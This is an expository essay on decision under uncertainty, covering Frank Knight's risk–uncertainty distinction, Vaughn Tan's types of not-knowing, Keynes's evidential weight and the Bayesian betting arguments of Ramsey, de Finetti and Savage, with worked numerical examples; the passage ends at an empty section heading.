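# Risk, Uncertainty and Trial and Error: Frank Knight's Distinction and Vaughn Tan's Account of Exploration

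## What a decision-maker may not know

People often have to choose before they can know how the choice will turn out. Sometimes they know the odds. A roulette player can't know where the ball will land, but can work out how often red should come up, and so what a bet on red is worth. A company launching an unfamiliar product has no such figure, and neither does a couple deciding whether to move abroad. Decision theory, the study of how people should choose among options whose results they can't know in advance, has a well-developed method for the roulette player. Scholars disagree much more about what the company and the couple should do, and about whether their position really differs from the roulette player's.

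The usual names for the two situations come from the American economist Frank Knight (1885–1972). In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases whose odds people can measure and "uncertainty" for cases whose odds they cannot, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. The book began as a thesis Knight submitted at Cornell in 1916 and later rewrote entirely. Fiorito and McCann, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial Profit*, credit Knight with identifying the distinction but find parallels to it in a textbook of the period by the economist Fred Manville Taylor, whom Knight praised several times.

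Vaughn Tan, a strategy consultant and an assistant professor (on leave) at University College London, has built on Knight's distinction. According to a profile at The Conversation, Tan's first book, *The Uncertainty Mindset* (2020), grew out of several years of fieldwork with teams that develop new dishes for high-end restaurants, including the Fat Duck. Since then Tan has written more than fifty essays on "not-knowing", a term that covers every kind of partial knowledge, including Knight's risk. Tan (2026) wrote in *River crossing (wk 9/2026)* that the core of the theory, which has four types of not-knowing, was settled, but that a book on it was still at the proposal stage. The theory has been debated far less than Knight's distinction, which people have argued about for a century.

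### The four parts of a decision problem

Both traditions treat a decision problem as having four parts: the available actions, their possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and the value of each outcome to the person choosing. Tan uses the term "formal risk" for a problem in which the person knows all four and is unsure only which outcome will happen.

With all four parts in hand, a person can work out the expected value of an action. This is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

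expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

The standard rule is then to choose the action with the highest expected value, or the lowest expected cost if all the outcomes are costs.

Tan illustrates this with an imaginary American maker of a fizzy drink. The firm is sure of nearly everything. Demand grows by four percent a year, long-term contracts fix the prices of its materials, and regulations keep competitors out. But bad weather might hit the harvest in the countries that supply its sugar. The firm's analysts, whom Tan assumes to be infallible, put the chance of a 1,000-ton sugar shortfall within two years at 20%. A shortfall would cost the firm $2 million in profit. The firm can protect itself by buying 1,000 extra tons now at $220 a ton and renting a warehouse for two years for $24,000, a total of $244,000.

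| Action | Cost if sugar runs short (20%) | Cost if it does not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the reserve | $244,000 | $244,000 | $244,000 |
| Do without | $2,000,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

The expected loss without the reserve is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000. Buying the sugar is better by $156,000, so the firm should buy it.

That answer is only as good as what went into it. To begin with, the 20% has to be right, or at least not badly wrong. The two actions break even when the chance of a shortfall is 12.2%, since 12.2% of $2 million is $244,000. If the real chance were 10%, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the firm would on average be wasting its money. The reserve also has to prevent the whole loss. Damp might ruin some of the sugar, or a bad harvest might hurt the firm in ways that extra sugar cannot mend. With a 20% chance of trouble, the reserve pays for itself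 only if it saves at least 61% of the $2 million. (In one respect the sum is unfair to the reserve, because it counts the full price of the sugar as a cost, although the firm could still put the sugar into its drinks afterwards.)

The other condition is that only the average matters to the firm. Without the reserve, the firm loses either $2 million or nothing, never the average of $400,000. The average is a sensible guide for someone who faces many gambles, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Knight thought that a sensible person would hardly ever treat a decision as completely isolated unless it put a whole fortune or a life at stake.

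*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the same problem with an example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it is worth 10,000 ducats on average. At a price of 9,000, a rich man does well to buy it, but a pauper doesn't, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt him much more. The drinks firm might be in the pauper's position. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt it, the reserve could be worth buying even at a 10% chance of a shortfall, when it costs more than it saves on average.

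For this reason most decision theorists replace money with utility, a number for how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. They calculate expected utility with the same arithmetic, but somebody now has to supply the utilities, which are harder to obtain than prices.

### Taking away the odds

Suppose now that the analysts are fallible. They have few harvest records and the climate is changing, so they will say only that the chance of a shortfall is between 5% and 40%. The expected loss without the reserve is then between $100,000 and $800,000. The reserve costs $244,000, which falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the firm should buy it. The firm should buy the reserve if the true chance is near 40%, but not if it is near 5%.

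A decision-maker can sometimes choose well without knowing the exact odds. Had the analysts said "between 15% and 40%", even the lowest expected loss would have been $300,000, and the reserve would still have been the better choice. The firm only needed to know whether the odds were above or below 12.2%. A gap in knowledge matters to a decision when filling it could change what the person does.

Under ambiguity, a decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, someone handed an unfamiliar coin that may be bent knows it can land heads or tails but has no basis for estimating the chance of either. If they had tossed the coin a thousand times and found it fair, they could confidently put the chance of heads at one half.

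Most real cases fall somewhere between the two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, when everything depends on the weather. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust the people who collected them and whether they apply to this particular day, so the statistics alone do not give her the odds. She could set the odds herself by asking how confident she is of good weather and writing down a number. The drinks firm could likewise pick 18% and finish its calculation. Many economists and philosophers think a rational person should do this, while followers of Knight doubt that the number means what the infallible analysts' 20% meant.

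### Taking away the list

In Tan's next version of the example, the drinks firm loses its protection from competitors. Rivals may now enter the market, and new drinks may reduce the firm's sales and the price it can charge. The firm doesn't know how likely these events are or the full range of what might happen, so it cannot write out the columns of the table.

An example from *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, makes the missing column easier to see. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep pulling the plants up by hand. She thinks the better choice depends only on whether the moth eats the cactus. If it does, the cactus is gone, and if it doesn't, she has wasted her resources. If she gives the moth a 70% chance of eating the cactus, she can put values on the results,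 weight them by their probabilities, and get an answer.

The conservationist has not considered that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. Her probabilities of 70% and 30% already add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for this outcome. The drinks firm could see that it was missing a probability, but nothing in her arithmetic shows that an outcome is missing, so she may get a bad answer without noticing. She has also overlooked some possible actions, such as a targeted chemical treatment or a different biological control, and she cannot choose them by comparing only the actions on her list, however good they are.

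Unawareness means that some possible actions or outcomes are missing from the decision-maker's list. Steele and Stefánsson call it limited awareness. On their definition, someone is aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes lapses of attention, as when a person comparing careers forgets to think about health, as well as possibilities for which nobody yet has the concepts. Steele and Stefánsson's example of a conservationist draws on Australian history. In the 1920s, a moth introduced to eat the prickly pear successfully wiped it out, but other imported pest controls turned out worse. A good result does not show that the decision-maker's list was complete.

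People have a reason to act differently if they suspect that their list is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this suspicion "awareness of unawareness" and its absence "unawareness of unawareness". A conservationist who believes she has thought of everything will simply do the calculation. One who has read about earlier introductions that went wrong cannot name what she is missing, but she has a reason to go more slowly or to find out more before releasing the moths.

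### Taking away agreement on what is good

Even if the analysts are infallible, put the chance of a sugar shortfall at 10%, and have listed every possible outcome, the firm's two owners may want different things. One cares about profit, calculates an expected loss of $200,000, and sees no case for a reserve that costs $244,000. The other would hate to let down shops that have stocked the drink for thirty years, and considers a shortfall as bad as losing $4 million. For that owner the expected loss is $400,000, so the reserve is worth buying. More harvest data would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how bad a shortfall would be.

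People who agree on how to rank the outcomes may still not know enough to choose between actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker thinks the chance of rain is 60% and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The best outcome is being dry with free hands, the next best is being dry but carrying an umbrella, and the worst is getting wet. If the walker scores these 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4 (40% of 10). If the scores are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the choice with the higher expected value changes, so the walker also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

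Such scores can be worked out for one person, for instance by asking what gamble between the best and worst outcomes they would swap for the middle one, but two people's scores are harder to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as a holiday, and who would both swap Bangkok for a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Their preferences match exactly, yet the three cities might range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. Adding their scores is meaningless without some further assumption, so the two owners of the drinks firm cannot settle their quarrel by averaging theirs.

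Even one person deciding alone may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Someone who can't say may know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can't calculate an expected value without a number for how good each outcome is.

### What follows from the gaps

Knight uses "uncertainty" to mean that the odds are unknown. Tan's "true uncertainty" also covers missing knowledge of actions, outcomes or values. Under either definition, these gaps may not differ in kind from risk. They may only be risk with poorer information, and a careful person may be able to fill each one with a best guess.

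When guessing is not good enough, people can fill some gaps in their knowledge by trying things. The conservationist might shut some moths in a glasshouse with a few cactuses and see what they eat, but the drinks firm cannot try out the next two years' weather.

If a trial is possible, she also has to choose whether to plan it in advance or explore. She could decide beforehand what to measure, such as the weight of cactus eaten in a month, and get a clear answer to that question. But if she puts only cactus in the glasshouse, she will not find out that the moths like native plants. She could instead fill it with whatever grows nearby and watch without a particular result in mind. She might then notice what was missing from her list, though she would find it harder to say afterwards how much her observations prove.

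## Knight's case that some uncertainty cannot be measured

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Economists of the time reasoned that competition would push a product's price down to the cost of making it, leaving a firm's owner with only the ordinary return on capital and work. Yet some owners grow rich and others go bankrupt. Knight's explanation was that entrepreneurs agree what to pay for labour, land and capital before they know what the product will sell for. Profit is whatever remains after these payments, and it can be negative.

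Change alone doesn't produce profit, because people would adjust in advance to a change they all foresaw. If candle-makers all knew that demand would fall by three percent a year, they would offer less for wax and labour, and none of them would gain or lose by it. Knight also makes the less obvious claim that there would be no profit even if people couldn't foresee each event, as long as they knew how often such events happen.

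### Bursting bottles and burning buildings

Knight took an example from the economist von Mangoldt. Some champagne bottles burst before they can be sold, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. If a producer fills 100,000 bottles at $10 each and loses 5% of them, the remaining 95,000 have cost $1 million, or about $10.53 each, and the producer sets the price accordingly. Competitors lose bottles at the same rate and do the same, so customers pay for the broken bottles much as they pay for the corks. It matters little whether the rate is 5% or 15%, provided it is steady and the producers know it.

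Losses are steady when a producer makes many bottles. If each bottle has a 5% chance of bursting, independently of the others, a producer of 100,000 will almost always lose between 4,800 and 5,200. A producer of twenty will lose one on average, but will lose none about 36% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time.

The owner of a single warehouse is in the same position as the person with twenty bottles. Insurance lets owners do together what a large champagne house does alone. If a thousand of them each have a building worth $100,000, and one building in 200 burns down each year, they can expect to lose about $500,000 a year between them. Each pays $500, plus a share of the running costs, and no longer faces a $100,000 loss. Knight thought it made no difference whether the owners form a mutual society or buy policies from a company, since competition would push a company's premiums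 down to the same level. He added that fires fit the textbook case less well, because a fire can spread from one insured building to the next.

A loss that people can turn into a regular cost is not a source of profit, so Knight concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that people cannot measure and therefore cannot pool. He called this "true uncertainty".

### Dice, fires and factory extensions

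Knight sorted judgements of probability by how people arrive at them, to show which uncertainties people can measure. With a perfect die, a person can work out the chance of a six by reasoning alone, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. He called this *a priori* probability. The throws are identical except for factors that are really indeterminate, and businesses almost never meet a case like that.

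People have to count past fires to estimate how many of a city's buildings will catch fire next year, because they can't work it out by reasoning alone. The count gives them a statistical probability. Buildings are not alike as throws of a die are, so the figure depends on which buildings people count together. Knight repeated a textbook warning that the lower death rate of American soldiers in the Philippines, compared with the population at home, didn't show that the Philippines was healthier, since the population at home included people of every age. Insurers therefore keep dividing their classes more finely. Even so, Knight thought nobody would confidently give a particular building a "real" chance of burning on a particular day.

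Knight called the remaining type an estimate. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to spend heavily on enlarging the works can do some sums, but must still judge how the extension will turn out. Nobody can deduce the chance that this judgement is wrong, and there are too few similar cases to count how often such judgements were wrong. Knight defined an estimate as having "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

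Knight insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do form a probability, and that they make two separate judgements, an estimate of what will happen and an estimate of how far to trust it. The manufacturer might put the chance of success at 70% and feel very unsure of that figure. Knight thought people's confidence in an estimate affects what they do as much as how favourable the estimate is, and he criticised the economist Irving Fisher for recognising only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself.

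Knight then qualified this argument. He wrote that after deciding, people tend to combine both judgements into a single degree of confidence. More importantly, he conceded that where only one decision is at stake, "there is no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. So a manufacturer who will only ever build one extension can treat an estimate of 70% much as a gambler treats known odds of 70%. The difference matters when someone tries to group decisions as the champagne producer groups bottles.

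### Why nobody insures business judgement

Insurers sometimes cover very unusual events. Knight mentions underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who would insure businesses against a coronation not taking place on schedule, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records. He thought this came close to pure guesswork, but he observed that the premiums cover the losses if the underwriters are competent and conservative. Mistakes on one policy offset mistakes on another, even though the events have nothing in common except that an underwriter judged them.

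An underwriter who prices conservatively can stay in business without having measured anything, for example by charging 5% of the sum insured for events that happen 1% of the time. The solvency of Lloyd's is therefore weak evidence that its underwriters knew the odds.

Still, Knight concluded from the example that uniqueness alone does not make a business decision uninsurable. One obstacle to insuring such decisions is that an insurer can assess a manufacturer's judgement only from its results, and a working life is too short to produce many. The other is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. An owner insured against failed extensions would have less reason to avoid them, and the insurer couldn't easily check how much care the owner had taken, because the decisive mistakes happen in the owner's thinking.

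Owners can do some of the pooling themselves. In a firm that makes many decisions, good guesses offset bad ones, and Knight thought this was an important reason firms grow. A promoter who founds one company after another expects some to fail badly and most to disappoint, and relies on an occasional great success. So, on Knight's account, a new company may be a true uncertainty for a founder who has put everything into it, but closer to a risk for a promoter with twenty others.

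Knight's theory of profit requires only that some uncertainty remain after all this pooling, but it is hard to test. In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, the business scholar Amar Bhidé (2025) finds the theory appealing but points out that nobody can observe profit in Knight's sense, which excludes the market's ordinary reward for bearing risk. The theory also does not imply that more uncertainty brings more profit, so comparing safe industries with uncertain ones would not show whether it is right. Economists have rival theories of profit with measurable variables. The existence of large profits therefore gives Knight's distinction little support.

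### How much evidence stands behind a number

In the year Knight's book came out, the English economist John Maynard Keynes published a different account of what a probability alone leaves out. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he separated the probability of a conclusion from its "weight". The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

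Keynes compared two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn. New evidence can easily change a probability that has little evidence behind it. If somebody draws balls from the first urn and puts each one back, the chance of drawing another white ball stays at one half even after a run of them. With the second urn, if every proportion was equally likely to begin with, a single white ball raises the chance that the next is white to two thirds, and ten in a row raise it to eleven twelfths.

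Weight is close to what Knight meant by the value of an estimate, but Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance, because he could hardly think of a clear case in which people should act on it as well as on the probability. He denied that a conclusion with more weight is more likely to be right, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Bhidé proposes one adapted from the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that people search until they find something good enough. An organisation can set a standard of evidence beforehand, and stop looking when it meets the standard or finds that it can't.

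Keynes returned to weight in his *General Theory* (1936). He explained in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his earlier chapter on the subject. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from this footnote.

Keynes was much bolder a year later in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article replying to critics of the book. He said that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and when a new invention will become obsolete, for which there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People must act anyway, so they assume that the present will continue, trust that current prices sum up the future correctly,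 and copy everyone else. Keynes thought these conventions can collapse without warning, causing prices and investment to collapse too.

Keynes's first examples, roulette, life expectancy and the weather, are increasingly uncertain. He then treats copper prices as impossible to calculate at all, but does not explain why they differ in this way from the weather, which he considers only moderately uncertain.

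### What Knight meant

Knight wrote obscurely, and economists still disagree about what he was claiming. In *Frank Knight*, a book chapter on why his theory failed to catch on, Bhidé quotes the economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, who sympathise with readers who decide that Knight had "no very clear idea of what he was talking about".

LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that Knight used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse through moral hazard or adverse selection. Adverse selection happens when insurance attracts mainly the people most likely to claim, so premiums rise, safer customers leave, and premiums rise again. Knight is usually read as claiming that people cannot put probabilities on some events. That reading makes him easy to refute, since anyone can name a number for how strongly they believe something, but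 LeRoy and Singell argued that he knew this.

LeRoy and Singell are right that Knight thought people assign probabilities to uncertain outcomes, and his remarks on moral hazard support them. But he ordered the explanation differently. He wrote that a typical business risk is uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable". He also thought that moral hazard limits how much fire insurance an owner can buy, yet he used fire as a standard example of a measurable risk. *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review 2010* (2010) quotes another passage that is awkward for their reading, where Knight accepts that "practical difficulties may prevent insurance even where the risk is determinate". If so, "uninsurable" and "uncertain" cannot mean the same thing.

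Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, think the difficulty arises before anyone estimates a probability, when people have to decide what might happen. Everyone who buys or sells fire insurance agrees that a house either burns down or doesn't. Buyers and sellers also agree on what a "lemon" is in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, though that market can break down because sellers know better than buyers which cars are lemons. On this reading, the manufacturer first uses intuition to work out what the extension might lead to, and only then assigns probabilities. Other people may not share the manufacturer's categories, which makes it hard to write a contract about them. Langlois and Cosgel think this is why, in Knight's theory, people form firms and put someone with good judgement in charge.

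This would make Knight's uncertainty a matter of unawareness, and some of his words fit. He said that profit would vanish if people knew all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each, which treats knowing the possibilities as a separate condition. But the "instances" that he thought people couldn't classify are mostly whole cases, such as buildings or business decisions, not possible results. A manufacturer who is thinking of extending a factory may have a good list of possible results but no similar extensions to count. Knight also allowed that the original estimate may be a probability judgement, which it couldn't be if it were only a sketch of the possibilities. He does mention events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that nobody could call them errors of judgement, but only as an extra item for completeness.

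Bhidé updates Knight more than he interprets him. He defines uncertainty as the doubt people feel when they know they are missing information, and deliberately excludes possibilities nobody has thought of. He also distinguishes doubts about one case from doubts about a group. To learn whether a drug works in general, researchers want thousands of patients and can ignore their individual stories. Jurors deciding a single case, such as a murder trial, learn more from a few fingerprints together with DNA and blood than from a great many fingerprints. Since people must fill the remaining gaps with imagination, two honest jurors can hear the same evidence and disagree. Bhidé, like Knight, sees such uncertainty as an ordinary part of life, and he thinks "radical" is the wrong word for it.

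The word comes from *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. In SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, a summary of the book, they use the example of Covid-19. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, but Kay and King think it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. They also reject the standard argument that people need a consistent set of probabilities because otherwise a bookmaker could sell them a series of bets that is bound to lose. They reply that rational people don't bet on most things. Bhidé reports that they also argue some outcomes, such as "winning the war on terror", are too vague to be given a probability.

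Kay and King say they follow Keynes and Knight, but they go further than Knight did. Knight thought that the manufacturer has a probability in mind and that, for a single decision, it works like any other probability. Kay and King's vagueness argument is the stronger of the two, because people who can't agree whether an event has happened can't count how often it happens. But the Wuhan question is precise enough to have a yes or no answer. Somebody could estimate a probability by dividing the rate of pandemics per century among places and months. The estimate would be very poor, but not obviously meaningless.

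### One case, many classes

That calculation illustrates the strongest objection to Knight, which he raised himself. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down", meaning if they accept a loose enough similarity. For example, someone could find out what proportion of factory extensions succeed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the manufacturer will gain $1 million if the extension succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. The manufacturer looks up how earlier decisions turned out.

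| Class of cases | Cases | Successes | Expected result of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factory extensions in the country | 200 | 120 (60%) | Gain of $200,000 |
| Extensions in the same trade | 40 | 16 (40%) | Loss of $200,000 |
| This manufacturer's past decisions of every kind | 10 | 8 (80%) | Gain of $600,000 |
| This manufacturer's past extensions in this trade | 1 | 1 (100%) | Gain of $1,000,000 |

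Every row is a correct count, but the rows support different decisions about whether to build. Keynes noted that, for someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies, using a narrower class inside a wider one adds weight. That is a reason to prefer extensions in the same trade to extensions in general. But anyone who keeps narrowing ends up with a single case and a success rate of 100%. Knight thought the manufacturer would rely far more on personal confidence than on any such count. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the manufacturer would be right.

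Fire insurers have the same problem. A warehouse belongs with brick buildings, with buildings near the docks and with buildings whose owners are careless, and each class may have a different fire record. So whether people can group a case seems to depend on who is classifying it. Knight conceded most of this. He wrote that estimates differ from statistical probabilities in "a matter of degree only", and that neither a perfectly uniform class nor a wholly unique case ever quite occurs. Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, found an elementary confusion in Knight's formulation and rejected his picture of a continuum. Dice do seem to differ in kind, because a calculation about dice starts from a full list of equally likely results, which no count of fires provides. But that separates dice from fires, while Knight's theory of profit depends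 on a break between fires and factory extensions.

The best defence of Knight is that insurers find out when they have classified badly. If wooden buildings burn twice as often as brick ones and a company charges both the same, it will see the mistake in its claims within a few years, and a rival can win over the owners of brick buildings by charging them less. The manufacturer, by contrast, gets only one result. If the extension fails, that is compatible with every row of the table except the last, and the failure comes too late to help.

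This defence makes uncertainty depend partly on who is classifying. A bank that lends to 500 manufacturers could learn which class predicts best, even though none of the 500 could. Knight's theory of profit is compatible with this, since it requires only that some decisions come up before anybody in the market has enough cases to group them. But the defence shows only that the manufacturer has no good way to check a probability for the extension, not that the extension has no probability.

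### What would make it a difference of kind

If risk and uncertainty differ only in degree, the difference should shrink as cases accumulate. One way to test this is to record people's estimates for unrelated events. If the events to which careful people give 70% happen about 70% of the time, their estimates would be about as well grounded as fire statistics, with the judgements themselves as the class of similar cases. Knight half expected this, since he thought that competent judgements become more predictable in large numbers. If, on some kinds of question, the best estimators still did no better than guesswork however long the record grew, that would be evidence for Keynes and against a mere difference of degree. Copper prices twenty years ahead might be such a question, though it would take a very long time to find out.

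More records also don't help when the thing they describe keeps changing. The price of copper depends partly on what traders believe the price will be, so after a sudden collapse of the kind Keynes described, earlier prices may no longer help predict later ones. Fire risks change too, as builders adopt new materials, but slowly enough for insurers to keep up. Uncertainty would differ in kind from risk only if conditions changed faster than cases accumulated in every class that anyone could sensibly use. This would be hard to prove about any particular decision.

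The clearest candidate for uncertainty that cannot be measured is the kind Langlois and Cosgel attribute to Knight, in which some possible outcomes have not been identified. Counting more successful and failed extensions will improve the manufacturer's estimate of the odds of success against failure, but it won't give a probability for an outcome nobody has thought of. The manufacturer could set aside 5% for "something else", but to work out an expected value, the manufacturer would also need to know how good or bad that outcome would be, and the counts give no information about that.

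## The Bayesian case that every uncertainty can be given a probability

Knight based probabilities on classes of similar cases, and he could find no class for the manufacturer's extension that everyone had to accept. In the late 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that a probability is how strongly a particular person believes something. On this view, a manufacturer who is 70% confident that the extension will succeed already has a probability for it, whether or not anyone has built a similar one. People who reason with these subjective probabilities, revising them as evidence arrives, call themselves Bayesians, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes.

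The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, turned the idea into a theory of decision. He contrasted his view of probability with two others. Objectivists apply probability only to things that repeat, such as tosses of a penny, so they cannot calculate which action is most promising when the result depends on whether a single proposition is true. Savage thought this a serious failing. Keynes held the other view, that a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a certain degree, which is the same for everybody. Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different probabilities. He admitted he had no strong argument that they must sometimes differ, but he would not believe that reasoning would always bring them to agree until he saw a proof.

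Gillies's chapter on Ramsey and de Finetti, *The subjective theory*, recounts Ramsey's objection to Keynes. Ramsey could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and he suspected that nobody else could, since people agreed so little about them. People do agree that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, but they can't say exactly what evidence that rests on. Even in the simplest cases, such as how far "this is red" supports "that is blue", nobody claims to know the answer.

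### Reading a belief off a bet

Ramsey didn't think people could measure a belief by how it feels, because the strongest beliefs come with hardly any feeling. Gillies gives the example of eating a slice of bread without any feeling of conviction that it will nourish rather than poison him. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far people will act on it, and bets are convenient for this because they have numerical odds.

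Suppose a psychologist wants to know how strongly the manufacturer believes the extension will succeed. She asks him to name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. After he names it, she decides whether to buy tickets from him or sell them to him at that price, and how many. If he thinks a ticket is worth 70p but says 60p, he may have to sell tickets for less than he thinks they are worth. If he says 80p, he may have to buy them for more. 70p is the only price at which he doesn't mind whether she buys or sells, so his probability is 70%.

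The sums have to be small enough not to hurt the bettor and large enough to make him think. Ramsey doubted that any sum of money would do both, and measured the stakes in utility instead. De Finetti at first used money, and got his students to set prices on Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there and nearly always did best.

De Finetti conceded that an exact degree of belief is a fiction, but he thought people need the same fiction whenever they apply mathematics to something they have measured. Gillies accepts betting as a measure of many beliefs, though not of belief in a universal scientific law. (Nobody could ever collect on a bet that a law holds everywhere and for all time.)

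### The sure loss

People could name any prices they liked for bets, but Ramsey and de Finetti argued that the prices should obey the rules of probability. If a person's prices broke those rules, someone else could make a set of bets with that person and be certain to win money.

Suppose the manufacturer sells a £1 ticket on success for 40p and a £1 ticket on failure for 40p. He takes 80p but must pay out £1 whether the extension succeeds or fails, so he loses 20p. If he prices the tickets at 70p and 50p, the psychologist sells him both for £1.20 and pays him £1, so he again loses 20p. He avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1, just as the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%.

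A more elaborate set of bets guarantees him a loss if he breaks the rule for combining probabilities. Suppose he prices a ticket that pays £1 if a rival opens nearby at 50p, and a ticket that pays £1 if the extension succeeds, with money back if no rival opens, at 40p. A ticket that pays £1 only if a rival opens and the extension succeeds should then cost 20p, which is 40% of 50p. If he prices it at 30p, the psychologist sells him one, buys one money-back ticket for 40p, and buys two-fifths of a rival ticket for 20p. If no rival opens, she keeps his 30p, gets her 40p back and loses the 20p, so she is 10p ahead. She is also 10p ahead if a rival opens, whether or not the extension succeeds.

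He names all these prices at the same time. Bayesians add a rule for changing them later. If he learns only that a rival has opened, his price for success should become the 40p he named for that case.

The converse is also true: nobody can devise a sure loss for someone whose prices obey the rules. Suppose the manufacturer prices success at 70p and failure at 30p, and the psychologist buys three tickets on success and one on failure for £2.40. She gains 60p if the extension succeeds and loses £1.40 if it fails. Weighted by his probabilities, her gain (70% of 60p) and her loss (30% of £1.40) are both 42p, so they cancel out. The same happens with any mixture of tickets, so she can never gain in both cases.

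Gillies proves both halves of this result, which he calls the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem. The theorem requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 99% chance to the price of copper rising tenfold next week, and 1% to its not doing so, is safe from a sure loss but would probably still lose money betting at those odds. In the subtitle of *La prévision* (1937), De Finetti distinguished the laws of foresight, which are logical, from its sources, which are subjective.

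### One price or two

The argument works only against someone who quotes a single price for both buying and selling. Gillies uses a share dealer to explain why a single price is revealing, but he notes that real dealers quote two. The drinks firm whose analysts put the chance of a sugar shortfall between 5% and 40% could do the same. For a ticket that pays £1 if there is a shortfall, it might pay up to 5p and charge at least 40p. For a ticket that pays £1 if there is no shortfall, it would pay up to 60p and charge at least 95p. Anyone who bought both tickets from the firm would pay at least £1.35 for a certain £1, and anyone who sold it both would get at most 65p and owe it £1. The firm can therefore avoid a sure loss without having a single probability for a shortfall.

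A gap between two prices shows that the fear of a sure loss can't, on its own, make the firm pick one number from its range. It doesn't prove that whoever sets the prices lacks a probability, because dealers need a gap to earn a living and to protect themselves against customers who know more than they do.

Kay and King object that rational people don't bet on most things. Ramsey had already argued that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. His argument applies to the firm, which must either buy the reserve of sugar or do without it, so doing nothing is also a bet. But its choice reveals very little about what it believes. If the firm buys, it acts as though the chance of a shortfall were above 12.2%, yet it might put the chance at 15% or 35%, or have no number in mind.

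Savage started from preferences instead of a market. The firm could be offered a prize that it wins either if sugar runs short or if someone draws a white ball from an urn of a hundred. It would rather bet on the shortage if the urn has one white ball, and on the urn if it has ninety-nine. It must switch somewhere in between, and the number of white balls at which it switches gives its probability of a shortage. Savage's first postulate is that a person can rank any two actions or else regard them as equally good. This rules out a range, such as five to forty white balls, in which the firm can't compare the two bets.

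Savage's defence of the postulate was partly personal. When he noticed that he had preferred one action to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. He did not see how he could refute someone who felt no such discomfort. But circular preferences resemble a contradiction in a way that being unable to compare two actions does not. Savage mentions a temptation to leave some pairs of actions unranked, and a follower of Knight could do so without breaking any rule of logic. Many people's choices don't fit a single switching point anyway, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961.

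De Finetti eventually gave up betting as a definition of probability, because he thought it belonged to the theory of games, and preferred scoring rules. One common rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.21 (70% of 0.09 plus 30% of 0.49). Saying 50% or 90% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and no opponent is needed. However, the rule still requires a single number, even from a person who would rather give a range.

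### Odds that are better or worse founded

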